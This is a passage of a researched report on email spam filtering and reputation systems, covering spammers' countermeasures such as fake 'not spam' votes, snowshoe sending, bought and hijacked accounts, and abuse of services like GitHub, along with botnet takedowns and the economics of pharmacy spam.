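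Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes a system that shows senders which of their campaigns Gmail users have marked as spam and gives them ratings for their domains and IP addresses. This is much less than Buchheit hoped for in 2007, when he wanted Google to publish its scores for everyone and a SpamAssassin developer replied that the project would love to use them. Showing senders their own records also carries some risk, because spammers can use them to see which campaigns are failing. Taylor and colleagues refused to sort users' junk folders by how spam-like each message was for a similar reason. Sorting would have made mistakes easier to find, but spammers who tested their mail on Gmail accounts could have learned from the order.

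### Fake votes

Because accounts are free, a spammer can open many of them, send spam to them and click "not spam". This is a Sybil attack, and Hearn wrote that it was "not a theoretical problem" at Gmail. In the illustrative formula, 40 clicks raised the shop's score from 50 to 83, and 40 fake accounts could do the same for a spammer. Giving clicks a heavy weight lets users correct the filter, but it also makes each fake account more useful to a spammer.

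"Not spam" reports are easier to manipulate than spam reports because honest ones are much rarer. In Zheleva and colleagues' data from a large email provider, users made about 1.5 million spam reports a day and only 30,000 "not spam" reports. Adding 30,000 fake reports a day would therefore double the number of "not spam" reports, but would increase spam reports by only 2%.

In 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a well-known spammer, and accused him of manipulating user reports (Virus Bulletin, 2010). Mizhen had paid the company $2 million to settle an earlier case and promised to stop sending spam to Hotmail users. An associate of his defended the new messages by pointing out that many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox, but those users were believed to be accounts that Mizhen had created for the purpose.

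Rao and Reiley report that 63% of all "not spam" votes at Yahoo came from accounts that had never voted "spam". Such accounts are normal, since 94% of users never report spam, but people who don't bother to report spam would not be expected to search their junk folders and cast most of the "not spam" votes. Some of them may have been honest readers retrieving a newsletter, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

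*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examines four months of votes from a large webmail provider and presents a method for finding fake voters. The method uses clustering to group accounts that behave alike, because an account that casts a few "not spam" votes looks like a careful reader when examined alone. Hundreds of accounts controlled by one spammer may all vote "not spam" on mail from the machines the spammer is using that week, while two honest users will seldom do so for the same dozen unrelated machines.

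The method found 1.1 million suspicious accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate applies to honest accounts, the method would wrongly flag 1,700 of every million. It was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods designed to find accounts that sent spam. Ramachandran and colleagues thought spammers had taken over most of the accounts from real users, while Rao and Reiley describe them as accounts spammers had created. The difference affects the remedy, because a provider can close a fake account, but a stolen one needs to go back to its owner, whose honest votes may be mixed with the spammer's.

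The attacks continued after this work. Bursztein reports at least four large campaigns of false "not spam" reports against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. He advises other companies to limit how much any one user or IP address can contribute, and to avoid giving too much weight to the errors that users report. This advice is in some tension with the design Hearn described, in which manual reports counted for far more than automatic ones. Limiting each account's influence partly reconciles the two, because a thousand people who each click once can still overrule the filter, while one person can't do so by clicking a thousand times. But the limit does little against a spammer with a million accounts unless the provider can recognise that they belong together.

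Bursztein also recommends testing each new version of a filter on a fixed set of correctly labeled examples. If fake votes have trained the filter to accept an old type of spam, the test will show this before the filter goes into use.

People also file false spam reports to hurt legitimate senders, and Bursztein found an underground advertisement about using Google's systems to take out a competitor. RepuScore's designers planned for both kinds of false report. Their central authority gives more weight to organisations with good scores and can exclude those whose scores are too low. In a simulation in which up to 30% of the participants colluded to rate one another highly and everyone else poorly, the colluders' scores kept falling. But the test was easy, because the colluders had spent the previous 30 periods sending more than 95% spam, so their ratings already carried very little weight.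 An attacker who behaved well first would have started with much more influence.

Zheleva and colleagues thought false reports were most dangerous to newsletters and other bulk mail. To block a personal email, an attacker would have to receive a nearly identical message and report it, which is very unlikely. Anyone can subscribe to a newsletter, and some honest readers report it too, so false complaints are hard to distinguish from real ones.

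### Who pays for the scores

To calculate reputation scores from user reports, a provider has to see wanted mail as well as spam. If it saw only the messages that people reported, it could not tell a shop with 10 complaints about 100,000 receipts from a spammer with 10 complaints about 20 advertisements. To score links, the provider also has to read the contents of the wanted mail.

Hearn discussed what would happen if end-to-end encryption prevented providers from extracting the features of messages. Each user's device could extract them instead and report them to a central service, but the service would then learn who was writing to whom and which links they shared. It also couldn't check that the reports described real messages, so spammers could invent them. In Gmail's system, a spammer who wants to cast false votes must at least send the spam and get it delivered, which takes resources.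 And if the program that extracted the features ran on everyone's phone, spammers could study it and learn what to change in their messages to avoid detection.

Researchers have since looked for compromises. *Sandi* (2024) describes a system in which senders can attach an endorsement to their messages and recipients can report them. It uses existing techniques to limit what each participant can see. Senders know their own scores, which gives them a reason to behave well. The system is not designed to block messages, so it would give existing spam filters another signal rather than replace them.

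Reputation scores also put new senders at a disadvantage. Singaraju and Kang noted that a high starting score helps spammers every time they change domains, while a low one is unfair to honest newcomers. Their experiments favoured a middling score, between 0.5 and 0.7. Providers seem to have become stricter as spammers used up more domains. Hearn described Gmail as having to let unknown senders through, but Word to the Wise warns that domains registered less than 30 days ago now have "really bad reputations", and blames spammers for this. Spamhaus advises new senders to increase their volume gradually, according to how recipients respond to each mailing. The delay does more harm to a spammer whose domain will be useless within hours of the first large mailing than to a legitimate business, which can usually tolerate a slow start, though it has done nothing to deserve one. Hearn suggested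 that an established organisation might countersign a newcomer's mail for a while, lending the newcomer some of its reputation.

The scores work better for providers with more users. In one year of Singaraju's trial, a small organisation collected enough mail to score about 105,000 IP addresses, while an email provider scored 12 million. A spammer the provider had already identified could still be unknown to the small organisation.

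Rao and Reiley report that the three largest webmail services increased their market share from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. Better spam filtering probably helped, since users notice it and it improves with the size of the service. But free mailboxes also got larger in those years and Gmail grew rapidly, and the market figures don't measure how many people switched because of spam. Smaller providers could close part of the gap in filtering by buying filters. Cloudmark sold internet providers and companies filters trained on reports from more than a million people, most of whom were not the buyers' own customers.

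## How spammers adapted to reputation systems

Once receivers began scoring addresses, domains and links, spammers had to replace those that scored badly. Some looked for replacements with no record, and others used ones with good reputations that honest people had built.

The easiest method was to consult the blocklists, which anyone can query. *Kelihos checks machines' IP addresses against DNS blacklists* (Grooten, 2013) describes a botnet whose software looked up each newly infected computer on several lists and sent spam only from the unlisted ones. This gained the spammers little time, because blocklists soon add an unlisted machine that starts to send spam, and the Policy Blocklist covers many home computers before they send anything.

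### Snowshoe sending

Snowshoe spammers rent fixed addresses from hosting companies instead of using home connections. They give each address a proper DNS name, register many domains, and send a modest amount of mail from each address. Spamhaus's *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009) describes the usual arrangement, in which one server, hidden on a separate network, produces the spam and passes it to the rented addresses for delivery. When a blocklist adds one range of addresses, the spammer changes a setting and the server uses another.

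Spamhaus quoted one supplier's price of $70,875 a month for nine blocks of 256 addresses, spread over at least five providers. Each block could send 8 million messages a day, so the price was about $31 per address per month, or $33 per million messages at full capacity. The supplier would replace a block that Spamhaus had listed, but only after 60 days. If Spamhaus listed all nine blocks after three days, the customer would pay for 60 days but reach servers that use the list for only three, raising the cost of reaching those servers to about $660 per million messages.

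Some spammers posed as small internet providers. In their study of mail at the University of Wisconsin, Mori and colleagues explain that these spammers bought bandwidth from a real provider, supposedly for their own customers, and often a block of 256 addresses. When complaints arrived, the spammers could blame a customer, or a customer's customer. Spamhaus said this excuse encouraged the real provider to disconnect only a small part of the operation. Some providers were also reluctant to lose a paying client.

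Mori and colleagues found two groups of professional spammers that the Spamhaus Blocklist had missed. Blocks of IP addresses that nearly all sent spam accounted for 5% of one university's spam in September 2007. Individual machines with their own domains and SPF records accounted for 23%, though they made up 0.64% of all senders. The blocklist, which Spamhaus then maintained by hand, covered about a tenth of the spam from professionals. The researchers built their own lists from a month of mail and tested them on the following month. The list of individual machines began to lose effectiveness after about three days, and the list of blocks after about two weeks.

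Spamhaus estimated that by February 2009 snowshoe spammers were making 20–30% of all connections to typical mail servers. A writer on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, recalled that they would take 50 IP addresses in a block of 256, so that nobody could refuse the whole block without also refusing mail from its other users. When people reported spam, the spammers took them off their mailing lists, which deprived blocklist operators of evidence. They also put text into images to avoid content filters.

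Spamhaus responded in October 2009 with CSS, its automated list of individual addresses. Two months later, Spamhaus' *Two month "snowshoe" trek results* (2009) reported that CSS had more than doubled the effectiveness of the Spamhaus Blocklist, and that many hosting companies had ended their contracts with snowshoe spammers after noticing the listings. It gave no percentages. If the older list still caught as little as it had at Wisconsin, a doubling would have left most snowshoe spam unblocked.

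Snowshoe sending continued, and Cisco's *Walking in a Winter Wonderland* reported in May 2014 that its volume had more than doubled since the previous November. Cisco traced one French advertisement to an address with a single complaint against it. Many other addresses in the same block also had one complaint each, and they all belonged to the same domain. Registration records linked the domain's owner to as many as 80 domains, some not yet in use. Each address looked nearly harmless by itself, but the shared domain and owner connected them. Gmail uses similar connections when it spreads scores between related features.

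### Free accounts by the thousand

A spammer who sends from a webmail account needs no IP addresses or domains of their own, because the provider's servers deliver the mail. Hearn called Gmail a real asset for spammers, since few filters could risk blocking a sender as large as Google. Spammers with accounts could also cast false "not spam" votes. Google opened Gmail to everyone in about 2006, and Hearn recalled that much of the anti-spam work over the next four years went into screening sign-ups.

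The standard obstacle was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as a row of distorted letters that people can solve more easily than programs. Spammers hired people to solve CAPTCHAs. Rao and Reiley report that the price per thousand fell from about $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues done with Google, reports that it was $0.70 by 2014. Human solvers were right more than 95% of the time, while a program that cost $30 a month was right half the time.

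Websites also limited how many accounts one IP address could open, but a spammer could get the use of at least 15,000 addresses for $250 a month. Because both obstacles were so cheap to overcome, sellers offered a thousand Yahoo accounts for $8.

Yahoo therefore had to judge many accounts by how they were used after sign-up. In 2011 people and programs opened 2.5 million Yahoo accounts a day, and the company deactivated half of them within a week. Replacing the deactivated accounts from one day's sign-ups would have cost about $10,000 at the 2014 price.

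Google tried to make bulk sign-up more expensive. Hearn built a system that could detect automated sign-up scripts by sending each visitor's browser a small encrypted program that was different every time. By his account, it stopped the existing scripts from working. The price of a thousand Gmail accounts rose from about $25 to about $100, while a thousand Hotmail accounts cost $10.

Hearn thought phone verification would make it hard to push the price of accounts much higher. When a sign-up looks suspicious, the provider sends a code to a phone number for the user to enter. Providers need a test like this so that people the filter wrongly suspects can still open an account, but spammers can pass it too. At about $100 per thousand accounts, it becomes profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk and discard the numbers.

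Thomas and colleagues tested this market by buying 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven sellers, at prices from $85 to $500 per thousand. Every account worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month. At that rate, a spammer who paid $100 per thousand would have spent about $310 for every thousand accounts that lasted the month.

During the study, the price of verified accounts fell by 30–40% because sellers had found a way to get phone numbers almost free. They solved one CAPTCHA at an internet phone service to get a new number, then used it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, each of which could verify five Google accounts. One CAPTCHA, which cost less than a tenth of a cent, therefore produced 25 verified accounts. Between October and January, this method accounted for 60–80% of the verified accounts that Google disabled.

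In January Google blocked the internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA, and limited other known internet phone numbers to one account each. The black-market price of accounts then returned to its earlier level. This is unusually good evidence that a defence worked, because sellers charged more only when accounts became harder to make. A wider block would have hurt honest users. Even among Google accounts verified with numbers from the most abused phone company, which supplied internet phone services, 41% were legitimate.

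The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports that a fake verification by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. Thomas and colleagues found that buyers paid about $0.20 in 2014, so phone verification in the United States costs little more to defeat than it did a decade earlier. The Cambridge researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

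These averages cover more than 500 websites and apps, most of which have nothing to do with email. A paid verification also does not always work. When the researchers tried to register American Facebook accounts, one supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. They attribute much of the difference to whether the supplier used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms can now recognise.

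A new account has no history, so some sellers let accounts age before selling them. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a trade in aged accounts and accounts that have already passed an identity check.

### Borrowed links

A clean account does not help a spammer if the message links to a shop that many users have reported. Hearn described a long contest in which spammers changed how they used links each time filters caught up.

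Spammers began with ordinary clickable links, and filters blocked any message that contained a known spam link. Spammers then broke up the addresses and asked readers to reassemble them, but many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell.

Spammers then began registering random domain names in bulk. Names ending in .com were too expensive, so they chose endings with cheap or free names, such as .cc. So much of the mail that mentioned these names was spam that the reputation of the entire ending collapsed, which also harmed honest owners of .cc names. The companies that sold the names then began to crack down.

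As cheap domains ran out, spammers put their links on domains that already had good reputations. They opened free blogs at blogspot.com and livejournal.com, or used link shorteners, which turn a long web address into a short one on the shortener's own domain. A filter could not block every link to blogspot.com without also blocking a lot of wanted mail. Hearn wrote that every shortener immediately became "a war zone" as its operators tried to protect their domain's reputation.

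Mail filters alone could not deal with spammers' pages on other people's websites. Google and other large hosts connected their spam filters to their hosting systems, which automatically removed a page when its reputation fell. The first versions were too slow, and Hearn worked on one that acted in real time.

Spammers also broke into ordinary websites and put their own pages on them. This worked less well because a small site seldom appears in legitimate mail and so has no strong reputation to exploit. But hacked sites were, in Hearn's words, a "great source of passwords".

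### Stolen accounts

According to Hearn, spammers turned to stolen accounts in mid-2010, when they could no longer make money from Gmail users with their older methods. Some began to break into accounts on an industrial scale and send spam to the owners' contacts. Many people use the same password on several websites, so a password stolen from a small shop may also open the customer's email.

Google's *An update on our war against account hijackers*, from February 2013, gives the same year and a similar reason. Less than 1% of spam reached Gmail inboxes, but spam was much more likely to get through if it came from someone the recipient had been in contact with.

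In 2011 the security company Commtouch attributed the move away from botnets to the success of blocklists and other scores for IP addresses, Softpedia (2011) reported. *Cyber-Criminals Shift to Compromised Web Mail Accounts for Spam Delivery* (eWeek, 2011) reported that Commtouch's technology chief also credited law enforcement, after American officials and Microsoft had disabled the Rustock botnet that March. Hearn and Google both saw the change in 2010, so that takedown cannot have started it, though it may have sped it up. Spammers were not short of infected computers either, as the number that became active each day rose from 258,000 to 377,000 between the first and second quarters of 2011.

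A stolen account gives a spammer a sending history, access to the provider's trusted servers, and a list of people who know the account's owner. To measure how attackers used those lists, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues compared 3,000 contacts of hijacked Google users with 3,000 randomly chosen active users in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014). Over the next 60 days, hijackers took over the contacts' accounts at 36 times the rate of the randomly chosen users' accounts. Bursztein and colleagues suggested that both people and filters are more lenient towards mail from a regular contact.

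Commtouch pointed out that a webmail provider would notice an account that suddenly sent thousands of messages and shut it down. To replace a botnet, a spammer therefore needs many accounts and a steady supply of passwords. Google (2017) found 3.3 billion stolen usernames and passwords from breaches at other companies, 12 million from fraudulent login pages, and 788,000 from programs that record what people type.

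Google's main defence was to check each sign-in even when the password was correct. Its system uses more than 120 variables to estimate the risk that the person signing in is not the account's owner. If Jones always signs in from Leeds and someone enters the right password from another continent, Google may ask for Jones's phone number or the answer to a security question. The system has to work on a huge scale, since one attacker tried stolen passwords on a million different Google accounts every day for weeks.

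Google said that these measures had cut the number of compromised accounts by 99.7% from the peak in 2011. Google could not count break-ins it failed to notice, so an outside check is useful. The testing organisation Virus Bulletin looked at spam that had turned up over eight months in its collections of otherwise legitimate mail (*VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts*, 2013).

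| Provider | Share of its messages that were spam |
|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1 in 115 |
| Hotmail | 1 in 325 |
| Gmail | fewer than 1 in 4,800 |

Virus Bulletin could confirm that most of the accounts that sent this spam were stolen, but not all of them. Its figures compare providers, not years, so they cannot be used to confirm the 99.7% figure. They do show that Gmail had far less of this problem than its rivals, and Virus Bulletin thought the technical skill of Gmail users could not explain the difference. Gmail users still received spam from stolen Yahoo accounts, because sign-in checks protect only the accounts of the company that runs them.

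The defence worked best against automated attacks. Some hijackers worked by hand, and Google recorded about nine such cases a day per million active users in 2012 and 2013. To measure how quickly these hijackers acted, Bursztein and colleagues entered 200 fake logins into phishing pages. Hijackers tried 20% of them within 30 minutes and half within seven hours. They tried fewer than ten accounts from each IP address, which made their logins hard to distinguish from those of ordinary users.

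A limit on the number of messages would seldom have caught these hijackers. On the day of a break-in, an account sent only 25% more messages than the day before, but to more than seven times as many different people. Counting recipients, as Japanese providers were advised to do in their sending limits, would have given a much clearer warning.

Spammers can also buy access to mail servers outside the large webmail companies. *Simple Mail Transfer Pirates* (Cisco Talos, September 2024) found one shop selling working server logins for about $6 each, at least twelve times the 2014 price of a phone-verified Google account. The buyer can then send from an established server and domain that few blocklists are likely to include.

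To find such logins, criminals try stolen passwords on many servers. When one works, they use it to send a test message to their own mailbox. Some spamtraps run by Talos, Cisco's security research group, accept the logins and deliver the test messages, so the criminals believe they have found a working account. When they start sending spam through it, Talos records the IP addresses they connect from, and those addresses lose their good reputations.

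### Mail that legitimate services send

Spammers can also get a respectable company to send their message without stealing anyone's password. Talos describes how they do this with sign-up forms. A spammer opens an account at an online shop with the target's email address and types an advertisement and a link into the name field. The shop emails the target to confirm the account, and the advertisement appears in the greeting where the customer's name should be. The email comes from the shop's own server and passes every authentication check.

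Event registrations and contact forms work the same way if they send the user a copy of the submission. The shop can prevent this by rejecting web addresses and long text in the name field, but many sites do not check for them.

Spammers could send email through Google's own products in several ways. In one, a spammer creates a quiz with Google's quiz feature, fills it in under the victim's email address, and then grades it. Google emails the victim the score together with the spammer's text. Because each quiz takes some setting up, Talos suspected that people were doing part of the work by hand.

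By 2026 spammers were using business software in the same way. Brown, also of Cisco Talos, described in April how they abused GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A user who changes a project's code adds a short summary and a longer description, and GitHub emails both to the project's collaborators. Spammers put a false invoice in the summary and a fraudulent support number in the description. Over five days, 1.2% of the messages Talos saw from GitHub's notification address had the invoice trick in the subject line. On the worst day, 17 February 2026, the figure was about 2.9%.

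Brown found a similar trick that uses Jira, a program companies use to manage projects and support requests. The spammer creates a project, gives it a well-known company's name, writes the fraudulent text as its welcome message, and invites the victim as a customer. Jira's maker, Atlassian, then sends the invitation with its own design and valid signature.

Spammers also exploit services and domains that do not send the mail themselves. Cisco Talos' *The n8n n8mare* reports a rise between October 2025 and March 2026 in emails that abused n8n, a service for automating tasks across different programs, to deliver malware and collect details of recipients' devices. In January 2025, The Hacker News' *13,000 MikroTik Routers Hijacked by Botnet for Malspam and Cyberattacks* described a botnet that exploited mistakes in other organisations' DNS records to send mail that appeared to come from their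 domains and got past email protections.

None of these reports estimates how much of the world's spam arrives through legitimate services, and Cisco sells products that defend against such spam. But the GitHub figures show why a sender's reputation does little to stop it. With 2.9% spam, GitHub would have scored about 97 out of 100 in Gmail's 2006 system, probably enough for its mail to go straight to the inbox. Refusing all of GitHub's mail would have blocked about 97 wanted messages for every three spam messages.

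Brown suggests that a company accept notifications only from the projects it uses, which means trusting individual projects rather than a whole domain. Brown also wants filters to detect text that does not fit the service, such as a demand for payment in a notice about code, and that requires reading the message. The third proposal is to watch for suspicious behaviour before any mail goes out, such as a new account that creates a project and invites hundreds of strangers. GitHub and Atlassian can do this best, because they can see which account is responsible and close it. A company that receives a false invoice can only report the account and judge the message by its contents.

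## Botnet takedowns and pressure on the spam business

Most of the defences described so far force a spammer to replace an address, a domain or an account. Internet companies, courts and researchers have also tried to disable the machines that send spam and cut off the income that funds it. If another botnet or funder takes over, these efforts may only displace the spam.

### How a few servers control a botnet

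An infected computer can't send spam until it receives a message and a list of recipients. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes how Cutwail, a large botnet, supplied them. In August 2010 the researchers identified 30 of its control servers and asked the hosting companies to shut them down. More than 20 went offline, and the researchers got access to 16 of the botnet's machines.

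An infection began with Pushdo, a small program that downloaded Cutwail's spam software and a list of IP addresses for the control servers. The infected computer then contacted one of those addresses and received a message template, a list of targets, a dictionary of 71,377 entries for making up names, and settings such as sending speed. It filled in the template differently for each recipient, tried to deliver the messages, and reported the results.

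On an average day, about 121,000 IP addresses belonging to Cutwail machines were online, or about 4,000 for each control server the researchers had found. If those servers disappear, the computers stay infected but no longer receive messages to send or lists of recipients. *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* reports that a handful of botnets sent most of the spam reaching one university, and that their machines used simple methods to find their control servers. Shutting down a small number of servers could therefore disrupt much of the world's spam.

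Storm, another botnet, was harder to disconnect. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that Storm's machines found one another through a shared directory, using codes computed from the date. Some infected computers relayed orders from a few master servers, so losing one relay made little difference. Each new machine tested whether it could reach a webmail company's server on port 25. A machine that couldn't, for example because its internet provider blocked that port, sent no spam, but the botnet's owner could still use it for other attacks.

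### McColo

McColo was a hosting company run from Moscow, with servers in San Jose, California. It hosted the control servers of several large botnets, including Srizbi and Cutwail. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to the botnets controlled from McColo.

No court ordered McColo's closure. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* explains that the *Washington Post* reported on the company in November 2008, using evidence from security researchers, and that the two networks connecting McColo to the internet then cut it off. Three days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it through a third network, Telia. The botnets started sending spam again, but Telia cancelled the connection within hours. This brief return is good evidence that disconnecting McColo's servers had caused the earlier fall in spam.

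Estimates of the fall in spam after the McColo takedown, the largest of its time, ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw delivery attempts drop by about 60% and thought the lower figures came from organisations that counted spam after their blocklists had removed most of it. Suppose a server receives 1,000 spam attempts a day, 600 of them from McColo's botnets. Its blocklist refuses 570 of those 600 and 200 of the other 400, so 230 get through. When the botnets stop, attempts fall by 60%, but the number getting through falls only from 230 to 200, or 13%, which users would hardly notice.

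Spam began to rise again after two weeks. Martin reports that Google's spam figures had returned to their earlier level by the second half of March 2009. Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less mail, or running botnets below capacity to avoid attention. Spamhaus had already seen some of the control servers move to Russia.

The recovery was uneven, as Mori and colleagues found when they followed Srizbi at several sites. They could recognise its machines because the virus used its own network driver, which gave the opening packet of each connection an unusual combination of settings. To estimate the botnet's size, they compared the Srizbi addresses seen on the same day at the University of Wisconsin and at a company in Tokyo:

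```
total = (seen at Wisconsin × seen in Tokyo) / seen at both
```

If the Wisconsin site records 160,000 machines, the Tokyo site records 120,000, and 80,000 appear at both, then the Wisconsin site has recorded two thirds of Tokyo's machines. If it has also recorded two thirds of all the others, the total is 240,000. The actual estimates for April 2008 were between 210,000 and 275,000 a day. The method assumes that each machine's targets are random. If the busiest machines tend to reach both sites, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

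The Tokyo company's logs show what happened to Srizbi's spam and to everyone else's. These are monthly averages from the study's counts, in millions of messages:

| Source of spam | April–July 2008 | January–March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| All other sources | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Total | 22.0 | 12.0 |

The second row fell slightly, although it was climbing by March. It would have risen by about eight million if other botnets had taken over Srizbi's spamming. At a Japanese research network, however, spam had almost returned to its old level by April 2009. Cutwail also recovered from the loss of McColo and peaked in May 2009, when it sent an estimated 46.5% of all spam. Only some of the spam moved to other botnets, and it did not go to the same recipients.

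Srizbi returned two weeks after the shutdown in a newer version that never spread as widely as the original. In February 2009 Microsoft added Srizbi to the removal tool it distributes to Windows users, and this may have held the new version back. The owner of a disconnected botnet can recover it by regaining contact with the infected machines, but has to reinfect any that have been cleaned.

### Rustock

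Microsoft persuaded a federal court to let it take computers believed to control the Rustock botnet, and on 16 March 2011 it and law enforcement agents seized them from hosting companies in seven American cities. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels take a nose dive as Rustock apparently taken down* (2011) gives an estimate of 815,000 infected computers run from about 26 servers, but eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports that 96 servers were seized.

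Within a week, worldwide spam fell from about 52 billion to 33 billion messages a day, according to the security company Symantec. But Symantec's total for March was only about 2% lower than before, which it attributed to other botnets increasing their output. One of them, Bagle, was sending 8.3 billion messages a day, many of them advertising online pharmacies, which had been Rustock's speciality.

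The monthly total is weak evidence of displacement, because Rustock was still running for the first half of March. A month with two weeks at 52 billion messages a day and two weeks at 33 billion averages 42.5 billion, which could be close to February's level if spam had been rising before the raid. The weekly figures show no net replacement at first, since the fall of 19 billion a day was larger than the 13.8 billion that Symantec attributed to Rustock at the time of the takedown. Such estimates are rough, though. Virus Bulletin reported that Rustock had recently been sending around 80 billion messages a day, more than Symantec's worldwide total.

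### What a million messages cost and earn

Whether someone replaces a lost botnet depends on how much money its spam makes. To measure this income, Kanich and colleagues infected eight of their own machines with Storm in spring 2008 and let them relay the botnet's instructions. The researchers changed the links in some of the spam so that they led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's site, which recorded visitors but took no payment details.

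| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

Blocklists explain only part of the three quarters of messages that no server accepted, because many of the addresses did not exist. In Cutwail's records, which separate the causes, servers accepted 30.3% of messages. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the failures and blocklisting caused 16.9%, so blocklisting stopped about 12% of all attempts. Its true share could be higher, because some of the connections that timed out may also have been refusals.

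Blocklists caught most of the infected machines. Within 18 hours of coming online, about 90% of Cutwail's machines were on at least one of the blocklists that Cutwail checked, and 81% of the Storm machines in the experiment appeared on the Composite Blocking List. But a listing stops mail only to servers that use the list, and many small domains appeared to have no effective defence.

Large providers stopped nearly all of Storm's spam, but at different stages. Hotmail refused most of it during the connection, and none of the pharmacy messages reached the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts there. Gmail accepted much of it and then put it in the junk folder, and about 7 in every 100,000 messages reached the inbox. The researchers warned against ranking providers on one campaign, but Gmail's result shows that filtering after acceptance could also work very well against a botnet.

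The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers controlled machines that handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so they estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year in pharmacy sales if it kept sending at the same rate. The estimate is based on very few orders, and chance alone could easily have made the count 20 or 40 instead of 28.

The spammer receives only part of that revenue. Most pharmacy spam came from affiliates, independent advertisers who worked on commission for a programme that ran the shop, charged the cards and shipped the pills. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2012) examined the leaked records of SpamIt, one of the largest programmes, in *PharmaLeaks*. Between June 2007 and April 2010, SpamIt took $92 million from about 704,000 orders, or $131 per order. A 40% commission would be about $52 per order.

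At $50 per sale, a spammer breaks even when

```
sales per million messages = cost per million messages / $50
```

At $30 per million messages, a spammer breaks even with one sale for every 1.7 million messages. At $33, roughly the price of the snowshoe service described earlier, it takes one for every 1.5 million. Storm made one sale for every 12.4 million, so its spam earned about $4 per million messages and would have lost money at either price. Snowshoe mail reaches more readers than botnet mail, so its higher price is easier to recover.

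Kanich and colleagues found retail prices of around $80 per million spam messages and concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, at much lower cost. SpamIt's records support this conclusion, since Storm's operators were among the affiliates that McCoy and colleagues studied.

Cutwail was rented out, and its accounts suggest how cheap sending could be. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that its operators made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million from June 2009. Their servers recorded 1.7 trillion delivery attempts over about the same period, or $1 to $2.50 per million attempts. The true price may have been lower because the researchers had only half to two thirds of the servers, or higher if the income figure leaves out the operators' costs. flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy* quotes one such cost from the researchers' paper, a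 recurring $1,500 to $15,000 to add and replace infected machines. A list of 1.5 billion email addresses was worth another $10,000 to $20,000.

At Cutwail's prices, a campaign as successful as Storm's would have made a profit of $1.50 to $3 per million messages. A filter that hid half of those messages from readers would cut the income from $4 to $2 per million. The campaign would then lose money at the higher price and make $1 at the lower one. A takedown that forced spammers to use a more expensive botnet would also reduce profit, so filters and takedowns reinforce each other. Both raise the cost of making a sale, but spammers would still earn a commission on each one.

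### When the paymaster closed

SpamIt closed in autumn 2010, and worldwide spam began to fall in early October. Krebs (2011), a journalist who covers computer crime, reported that Rustock's output dropped steeply after the closure and from Christmas Day was below 0.5% of all spam. Nobody had shut down Rustock's servers, and the infected computers were still receiving instructions from them, but they were now faking clicks on online advertisements, which they had previously done on a smaller scale. Rustock went back to sending pharmacy spam on 10 January 2011.

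Closing a programme can affect many botnets at once. SpamIt had 484 affiliates, and the same programmes paid the operators of MegaD, Grum, Rustock and Storm. Savage (2013), who worked on several of these studies, says that about 80% of a programme's revenue comes from 10% of its affiliates. At SpamIt, that would be some 48 people or groups bringing in $74 million.

Affiliates could change programmes easily, and successful ones negotiated higher commissions by threatening to leave. An affiliate whose programme closed still owned a botnet and needed only a new shop to advertise. The fall in spam that began in October lasted at least until the end of the year, while Rustock stopped sending spam completely for about two weeks. The programme's closure therefore displaced spam too, partly into advertising fraud and later to other pharmacies.

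Displacement did not fully restore spam's earlier share of email. In *PharmaLeaks*, a June 2012 blog post with the same title as the study, Krebs (2012) cited Symantec figures showing that this share had recently reached historic lows, though it had been rising slowly since April. By then SpamIt had closed, Rustock had lost its servers, and the card companies had begun to act against pharmacies. The timing is consistent with a lasting combined effect but can't show how much each event contributed.

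### Pressure on card payments

Savage says the Click Trajectories project aimed to find the resources that would cost spammers most to replace. For the project's 2011 study, researchers bought goods from shops advertised in spam and asked the banks that had issued their cards where the money went. Payments for the 76 purchases they traced went through 13 banks. Three of those banks served the shops advertised in more than 95% of the spam.

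A spammer can replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars, but arranging a new bank takes days or weeks, and few banks accept such risky customers. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain that a bank commonly withholds 10% of a high-risk shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. SpamIt took in about $2.7 million a month, so under those terms a bank would have held between $0.8 million and $1.6 million of SpamIt's money at any time. If the bank closes the account over a complaint of illegal activity, the shop may lose all the withheld money.

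The study's publication had some effect by itself. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that the Norwegian parent of DnB Nord, one of the banks, had confirmed that it no longer worked with the customer concerned. From late 2011, companies whose products the shops counterfeited began to put pressure on the banks systematically. An investigator bought something from a shop to identify its bank. The company then complained to the card network, which told the bank to act or pay a fine.

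McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes for about two years and recorded what happened to their next purchase each time a merchant account went out of use.

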